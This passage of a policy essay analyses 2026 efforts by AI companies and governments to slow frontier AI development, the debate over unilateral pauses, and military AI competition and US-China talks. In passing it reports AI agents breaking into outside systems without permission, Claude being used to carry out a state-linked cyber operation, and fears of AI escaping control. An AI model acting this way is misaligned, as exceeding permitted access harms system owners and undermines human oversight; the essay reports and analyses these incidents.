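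Competition has not stopped companies from adopting safety practices. Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at a reasonable cost to the company and without being sure that its models had reached the relevant danger threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organisation METR, reports that of twelve companies with published safety policies, eight had set conditions for halting development plans.

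### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition itself can improve safety, and describes how this works in recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

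As evidence, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic publishing its first in 2023. But governments were also pressing companies to adopt such policies. Before its AI summit that November, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The idea did not begin at Anthropic either, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with introducing responsible scaling policies.

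Amodei also makes the larger claim that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. Nobody can observe that world, but a researcher could test whether recruiting drives the race to the top. If it does, companies that lose more candidates because they lack a practice should adopt it sooner. Companies should also be quicker to copy practices that candidates can see than those hidden inside a company. The researcher would need to know when companies adopted each practice, including practices that nobody copied and those that governments had requested.

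Companies that imitate each other's improvements might also imitate retreats, so the test should cover both. Two months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Google DeepMind tightened its own policy. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company began tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. That same month, Altman left the promise to step aside out of OpenAI's principles. Both changes may have been unrelated to Anthropic's, and two cases cannot establish a trend.

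A successful safety-minded company also speeds up the race. Amodei accepts that a leader has more influence on its rivals but also "accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. To weigh influence against acceleration, a researcher would have to check whether rivals copied Anthropic's safeguards and whether they brought their own launches forward after Anthropic's.

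Amodei compares the race to the top to Adam Smith's invisible hand, Dawes's example of self-interest that helps other people. The comparison fits precautions that attract staff or customers, because a company gains by taking them whatever its rivals do. It fits less well where safety is expensive. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, but does not promise to delay a model to do so. The most informative practice to track would therefore be one that delays a release for months, since recruiting benefits alone are unlikely to make up for such a delay.

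## The AI companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Employees of the leading companies had asked four months earlier for a way to slow the whole field, and several of their chief executives had since taken up the idea. The table shows what each step committed anyone to.

| Step | What it promised | On what condition | Who can check |
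|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing; it asked the US government for help | None | Nothing to check |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic would admit outside evaluators | None, but limits on speed would need other companies and governments | The evaluators |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies would set up controls, audits and board oversight | None | Auditors, who report to each company's own board |
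| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | A six-week training delay and a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | None, though the wait is an experiment | Perhaps the evaluators |

### From a petition to a plan

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that AI research may soon speed up beyond human control once AI does much of it, and that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

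Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge would help in an assurance game, but company leaders in a prisoner's dilemma could also sign sincerely and keep racing.

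In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had followed OpenAI in pausing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Both companies also built monitoring systems that can stop a model automatically. Anthropic's pause resembles conditional cooperation, but its own models had also entered outside systems without permission, so it had a reason to pause regardless of what OpenAI did.

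In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

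His plan has three steps. The first is outside evaluation, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They would check safety commitments and report incidents. The second step, common limits on the rate of progress, needs the other companies in democratic countries to cooperate, and the third also needs authoritarian governments to cooperate. Anthropic did not promise to go more slowly than its rivals. Musk, Altman and Hassabis supported the plan the same day, but this committed them to little, because the limits on speed would apply only once everyone had agreed to them.

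### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee all of this.

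None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord's most useful provision for a slowdown may be that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, because players in a repeated game who talk can ask about a suspicious move before they retaliate.

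Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products the same day, including a personal assistant. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

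The releases continued in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. On 10 November, Musk predicted that Grok 5, the next major model from his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. Google and Meta had signed the accord, but it did not require them to hold back any models.

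These launches are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they seem, because the companies had probably begun work on the November models before Amodei's first essay, and he had said that pacing did not mean halting training. A better test is how the companies treat the models they had not yet begun to train.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect it against theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model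 over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

Anthropic will develop a new model as before, but will wait 14 days before using it for AI research. Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI from building its own successors without human understanding. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and a power to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

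The public cannot easily check the training delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. An evaluator would need to see the schedule from before the decision to answer that. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake delay. The 14-day wait should be easier to verify, since an evaluator can look up when researchers first used a model.

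Neither measure depends on what rivals do. The delay resembles the limited disarmament initiatives that Plous proposed. But Plous wanted such initiatives to be clearly visible, and Anthropic did not say what response from its rivals would lead it to extend the delay.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated the effects using a model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

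| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

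A short wait can matter more than a longer one-time delay because it is repeated for every new model. Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken about 11 days with the new one, so they lose about three days. Over five such waits, they lose about 16 days. Anthropic delayed pretraining only once, and its researchers could keep improving their methods during the delay.

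These estimates are uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei proposes a wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid such a rule by introducing many small improvements, much as navies built cruisers up to the treaty limit.

The estimates also leave out how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks of security work could protect the next model from theft even if the delay postponed dangerous AI by only three days. Still, the estimates are a reason not to treat the training delay as a large sacrifice of speed, since it may delay Anthropic's next product by weeks while hardly changing when the most dangerous systems arrive.

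Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that lack adequate safety measures. Officials can measure computing power, but they would have to argue with each company about what counts as adequate.

### Law, investors and outsiders

#### Competition law

Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and he probably has competition law in mind. American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay new models might count as restricting output. Good intentions don't make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

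A company may slow down by itself, but it has to be careful about inviting others to follow. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. On a call with analysts, its chief executive had said Valassis would stop undercutting the rival, but would return to a price war if the rival did not respond in kind. A public offer to pause AI training for as long as competitors do has the same structure, although its purpose is different. A law that set the same speed limit for every company would avoid the problem, and companies may lobby for one together.

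#### Investors

Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion. Basu reports that its prospectus had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Shareholders who bought at the listing had been warned of the danger, but they also paid for growth. Altman's reason for delaying OpenAI's listing suggests that he expects public shareholders to make cautious decisions harder. Private investors who put in $30 billion would presumably also want a return.

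#### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among the accord's signatories would leave out Chinese developers and smaller American ones. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that a company needs a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. He adds that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first claim, since only a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions. Whether the second claim holds depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the other companies are. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

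#### The lead over China

Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60- to 90-day wait set American companies back five months while Chinese companies kept their current pace, it would use up most of a six-month lead, or somewhat under half of a twelve-month one. By his figures, the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down enough to gain the "year or two" he hopes for, unless China slowed down too. He therefore wants stricter controls on chip exports alongside international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

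Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, and that an international agreement is therefore probably needed. Export controls might extend the American lead somewhat, but probably not by that many years. This disagreement is more about how quickly researchers can learn to make superintelligence safe than about China.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the companies have a selfish reason for wanting a slower race. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by using fear to obtain rules that would favour it over smaller competitors. When Anthropic proposed a pause in June 2026, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the idea "cost-free" rhetoric, "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to The Executive Brief. The economist Luis Garicano suspected that the leading companies wanted to stop others from releasing open-weight models,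 which anyone can download and which compete with their own.

The charge that the rules would protect leading companies from competition is plausible for some of them. Audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a joint freeze would protect whoever was ahead when it began. A ban on open-weight models would remove cheap competition.

It fits a waiting period less well, because such a rule most restricts the company with the strongest new model and gives the others time to catch up. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules and to keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either. Marcus's objection that the appeals required no sacrifice was fairer in June than after the November delay, although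 Anthropic had raised its $81 billion by then.

Motives may matter less than Sacks suggests. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also expect to profit from rules meant to prevent it. Legislators could judge each proposal by whether it reduces the danger and whether it burdens the leading companies at least as much as everyone else.

### Should a careful company stop first?

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In November several writers on AI safety debated whether a careful company should stop even if its rivals do not.

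The writer Scott Alexander began the debate with *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop whatever others do, and that safety-minded employees should resign. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably not happen. He calls everything else Plan C and expects many of the futures that turn out well to come from it.

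Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C, in which safety-minded companies build a lead over the others and agree to pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous. During the pause, they work on making one system safe, which they release right before the others catch up. If these companies stop now, nobody is left to carry out the plan.

#### Plan C as a strategy

Under Plan C, the careful companies race in the early rounds and cooperate near the end. Repetition does the least to encourage cooperation at that point, because there may be no later rounds after the first superintelligence. The companies would also have to know how close their less careful rivals were, or they would release their system too early or too late.

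The late pause could still work if every careful company feared a catastrophe more than it wanted to win. The companies would then be in an assurance game, where cooperation depends on trust rather than threats, but they would have to build that trust while racing one another. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree on a pause.

#### A pause that can end

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one frontier company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the other companies do not follow, it resumes training.

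This is close to tit-for-tat, since the company starts with restraint and then responds to its rivals. A company that offers to pause only once the others have paused also responds to its rivals, but it starts by racing. If every company makes that offer, they all keep racing, even though each would have followed if one had gone first.

Irving also disputes the idea that a conditional promise is always easier to obtain than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do. His own plan has the same difficulty at a later stage. If one rival pauses half its training and another says nothing, the company must decide whether to stay paused. It could make this easier by announcing in advance when it will decide and what it will count as a response.

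#### When stopping is worthwhile

The value of going first depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gives an example in which the chance of things going well is about 80% if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. He argues that stopping alone is then a bad bet.

He leaves out the chance that others follow. Suppose a careful company has a 50% chance of winning the race, nobody else pauses unless it does, and a general pause leads to a good outcome 95% of the time. If the company stops for good and nobody follows, a rival wins. If it pauses and later resumes, its chance of winning falls to 40%. The last two columns show how likely a general pause must be for going first to be worthwhile.

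| Good outcome if the careful company wins | Good outcome if a rival wins | Needed for a permanent stop | Needed for a pause that can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 29% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

A company can justify a pause that can end with much less optimism about rivals, because it loses only part of its position if the pause fails. A permanent stop makes the most sense to someone who thinks even the careful company would probably fail, as in the last row. This agrees with Alexander's claim that SURA's supporters must assume, among other things, that alignment is very unlikely to succeed in a race.

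Mowshowitz grants that a global pause may well not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks moderate forms of unilateral restraint probably help Plan C as well as Plan A, because racing uses up time that safety researchers need, and people who resign in protest make the danger more visible to the public and to politicians. He also separates what one employee should do from what would happen if every careful person left, since one resignation may raise the alarm without ending a company's safety work. If his arguments are right, the table should show a higher chance of a general pause and a lower value for continuing to race.

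#### Who is the careful one?

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that anyone can use the reasoning behind Plan C. Each competitor can believe that it has good intentions and must therefore get ahead of competitors with bad intentions. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them.

His objection changes the calculation. Suppose two companies each believe that the second row of the table describes them, so each gives its own victory an 80% chance of ending well and its rival's a 20% chance. Each will then stop for good only if a general pause is at least 40% likely. They cannot both be right, and an outsider who cannot tell which one is right would give either company's victory a 50% chance of ending well. To that outsider, any chance of a general pause justifies stopping. People who all want to avoid a catastrophe can therefore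 keep racing because each is confident in their own carefulness. Buterin's argument is much weaker, however, if one company really is much safer and has evidence that outsiders can check.

Alexander answered that he had always preferred a mutual pause, with a pause among the careful companies as his second choice. His reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, compares stopping alone to unilateral nuclear disarmament, or to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead imagines a world where firing more than a hundred nuclear bombs would ruin the world's harvests and cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough bombs to seize power by threatening to do this. Another races to build them first and make the same threat, intending to disarm the first country afterwards.

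The two comparisons differ on the factual question of whether building the technology is itself dangerous. A country that keeps its nuclear weapons can deter an attack without ever using them. But if a careful company's AI might escape control, building it adds a new danger, even if it also keeps a worse company from winning.

#### Could development start again?

Irving's plan also assumes that a paused company can resume. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, doubts that the industry could, arguing that investment drives recent progress and that a pause would probably become a long AI winter once investors lost confidence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits.

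Both may be right, since humanity could return to AI after ten years, but a company that paused alone might lose its investors and best researchers within months. Anthropic's delay avoids this risk because its other research continues and training is due to start in January. The delay also gives rivals little time to respond.

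## The military AI competition between states

While the heads of the AI companies discussed a slower pace, the Pentagon was trying to put their models into service sooner. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of having the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and instructed officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In 2022, Xi Jinping had promised the Communist Party congress that China would speed up its development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". These statements do not show whether either government would prefer mutual restraint, and their preferences may differ for drones, nuclear command and the most capable general models.

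### What armed forces compete over

Analysts cannot watch all the video that drones and satellites collect, so armed forces use AI to pick out possible targets. The Pentagon began Project Maven for this purpose in 2017. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that some of them spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that a machine chose its targets and said analysts had to check each one independently.

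The war in Ukraine is driving the military competition in drones. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the film-maker and technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) estimates that drones cause 70% to 80% of Russian casualties, and that Ukraine made more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. Such figures come largely from the Ukrainian side, which has reason to advertise its success. Ukraine expects to make about 10 million drones in 2026. Chinese manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million, presumably including civilian models, while the Pentagon plans for 300,000 by 2027.

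Most of these drones still need a human pilot, and jamming can cut the pilot's radio link. A drone that recognises its target can finish the attack after the link is lost. Both armies also avoid jamming without autonomy, by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a small Nvidia computer, of a kind sold for robots, in a Russian drone that searches for targets by itself.

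In cyber operations, a state can benefit from a leading model without having built one. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organisations, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation.

The Pentagon depends on AI companies that set their own limits. In February 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models. Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained similar limits. Even so, other companies could see that if they refused a government's terms, they might lose its business and help a competitor.

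The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year. China publishes no comparable figure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that estimate is old and covers different kinds of spending. Both sums are far smaller than the $725 billion that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026, so the military competition depends heavily on the commercial one.

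### Where haste becomes a dilemma

Ukraine would be unlikely to give up the drones that hold back a larger army, even if Russia gave up its own, so for Ukraine at least, the contest is closer to deadlock than to a social dilemma. States at peace, by contrast, may each want their officers to have time to think in a crisis but fear that an opponent will act first.

Ferguson argues that only AI could respond quickly enough to an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles. But if both sides automate their responses, both have less time to notice a mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In 2003 American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq, who had only seconds to decide, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security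 compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and share prices plunged within minutes. Nobody can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

The pressure may be greatest on a weaker nuclear state that fears losing its weapons to a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions a precedent, the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating part of the launch decision.

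Short testing is often sensible for a cheap drone in wartime, because its makers can send a better version within weeks if it fails. Software that advises commanders is more dangerous, because an error could start a war that neither side wanted. A state that deploys such software early gets all of the military advantage but shares the harm of an accidental war with its opponent. This can create a prisoner's dilemma. The United States has been reducing its checks. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of the office that independently oversees its weapons tests by about half, to 46 people. Laboratory tests may also miss ways an enemy would try to deceive the software.

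States cannot count a rival's AI capability as they once counted battleships, and tests of AI models often fail to show what the models can do in practice. Two states may therefore both expect to win a war. Suppose they dispute something worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 15. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, each expects 35 from fighting, and many peaceful divisions would be better for both. If each thinks its software gives it a 70% chance, each expects 55, and no division can give both that much. A state may also overestimate its chances because it does not know that its opponent has already broken into its systems.

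#### Jervis's conditions

According to Jervis, a security dilemma is severe when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. Drone warfare in Ukraine only partly fits these conditions. At the front, drones mostly favour the defender. Ferguson describes a zone 20 miles wide in which soldiers may survive for only minutes, and says Russia can no longer advance. Attack does better farther from the front, where Ukrainian drones hit Russian oil refineries up to 1,000 miles away.

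The cost of defence also depends on the defender's equipment. Stopping a Russian attack drone worth roughly $35,000 costs about $4 million with a Patriot missile, but only a few thousand dollars with an interceptor drone. The attacker can therefore exhaust a defender that relies on Patriot missiles, while a defender with interceptor drones can keep up cheaply.

The second condition almost always holds, since the same drone can protect a trench or lead an assault, and the two uses may differ only by an order or a software update. Ground combat in Ukraine therefore resembles Jervis's milder case, in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Cyber operations and strikes on command systems are closer to his doubly dangerous case.

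The worst case would be AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, because a country might then hope to destroy its opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such a system. Even if he is right, fear of such a system could make leaders quicker to launch in a crisis.

### Does the "arms race" label fit?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI competition was not an arms race. In an arms race, rivals increase their spending on weapons abnormally fast in response to each other, while AI took up only a small part of military budgets. He also compared AI to the combustion engine, a general technology with many military uses, rather than to a missile. The $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026 was still little more than 1% of American military spending, whereas Japan's navy took nearly a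 third of the government budget before the Washington Naval Treaty. The American share could grow quickly, however, and it leaves out most of what companies spend on models that the Pentagon also uses.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned in 2022 that governments tend to believe too readily that they are in a race. They cited American fears of a German atomic bomb and of a missile gap with the Soviet Union. In both cases, the United States greatly overestimated its rival's progress. Their argument is a reason to look for evidence before accelerating, but it cannot show that the present rivalry is imaginary.

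Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the story that China is racing to build superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him and adds that neither the United States nor China has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear race, that China does not publicly act as if it were rushing to build superintelligence, and that American technology companies benefit from the story.

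China's public restraint could be a pose, and its government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators also spoke of a "global AI race", saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. This doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a country can want to lead in factories, phones and drones without trying to build superintelligence first. If he is right, the United States is preparing for a race that China has not entered, and its preparations could lead China to enter.

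Scharre objects to the label "arms race", but he warns that military competition may lead armed forces to neglect safety whether or not it is one. The dilemma therefore remains even if his objection is right. The label still matters to governments, because an official who believes in a race is more likely to see a rival's ordinary investment as a bid for dominance.

#### The case for trying to win

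Ferguson wants democracies to compete harder. He argues that AI will decide future wars, that China has the factories and fewer old weapons to protect, and that proposals for a treaty or a pause are unwise because nobody could verify them. He thinks the United States should build huge numbers of AI-controlled drones and work closely with Ukraine, which he says has the best combat data. He blames obsolete American forces for what he considers a defeat in the 2026 war with Iran.

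His evidence supports buying drones better than it supports rushing frontier AI. By his own account, the United States had the world's leading AI industry when it went to war with Iran, but did badly because it lacked cheap weapons and an organisation that could use them. A more capable chatbot would not have provided either. Rushing AI also carries a different risk, since building too many drones wastes money, but rushing a system that a government cannot control may endanger its own citizens and those of other countries.

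### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A country with fewer good chips trains large models more slowly, so the controls should lengthen the American lead. Supporters who fear an AI catastrophe hope to use that lead for safety work.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so controls can increase safety by widening the lead but reduce it by raising enmity. If controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls from 0.4 to about 0.38. With these numbers, the controls make the race safer only if enmity stays below 0.75.

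The leading state also has to be willing to give up some of its lead by slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thinks this way will want to protect even a longer lead, and will see any slowdown as a loss.

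The controls have not been consistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls by restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because they wanted to develop their own.

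Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times predict that more curbs will only speed up that effort. They have an interest in discouraging the curbs, but the low orders are consistent with their prediction. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Both could be right, in which case the controls would slow China now but leave the United States with less influence over it later.

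The controls have a more basic weakness as a way to encourage restraint. Retaliation works in a repeated game because the other side can end it by cooperating. China cannot end the controls by slowing its AI development, because Washington has not offered to lift them in exchange. Some people have proposed lifting them in return for an AI safety treaty, but Ferguson rejects the idea because he thinks China could cheat and keep the chips.

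### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked them for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

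The UN arms conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

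The states that refused have some of the largest programmes, so their refusal matters more than the backing of the 98 supporters. China has expressed support for a ban, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover only those that choose targets indiscriminately and cannot be stopped after launch, which few armed forces would want.

Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without the holdouts, as they did with landmines in 1997. The landmine ban made the weapon disreputable and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But Russia, China and the United States never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine. They had been willing to do without mines only while they thought a Russian attack was unlikely.

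### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made more progress with each other, although most of it consists of agreeing to talk.

| Meeting | Result | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI | Any concrete commitment |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | How anyone would check |
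| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between governments | What it would cover |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An understanding about humans in military decisions | A written text |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the early talks modest. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two sides' different aims may have been one difficulty. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China mainly wanted the talks to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted to manage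 particular risks.

The Lima statement was probably easy to make because neither president wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. If human control is the better choice whatever the other side does, as giving up germ weapons was for Nixon, then a promise to keep it needs no inspectors but also changes little.

#### The incident channel

The White House said the United States and China had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses only the term AI. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident the new arrangements cover or what notice each side owes the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)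 reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

A channel could still help with false alarms. In the earlier example of permanent retaliation, each of two rivals had a 5% chance per round of wrongly appearing to cheat. Clearing up half of these mistakes by phone would raise the chance of restraint lasting ten rounds from 36% to 60%. However, a state that had really attacked would also call it an accident.

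Crisis communication also depends on both states being willing to talk. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of topics, modelled on the two armed forces' talks about safety at sea. Those talks have been held since 1998, but China cancelled them in 2022 to protest against an American politician's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to close such channels when relations are worst, which is also when an AI incident would be hardest to interpret.

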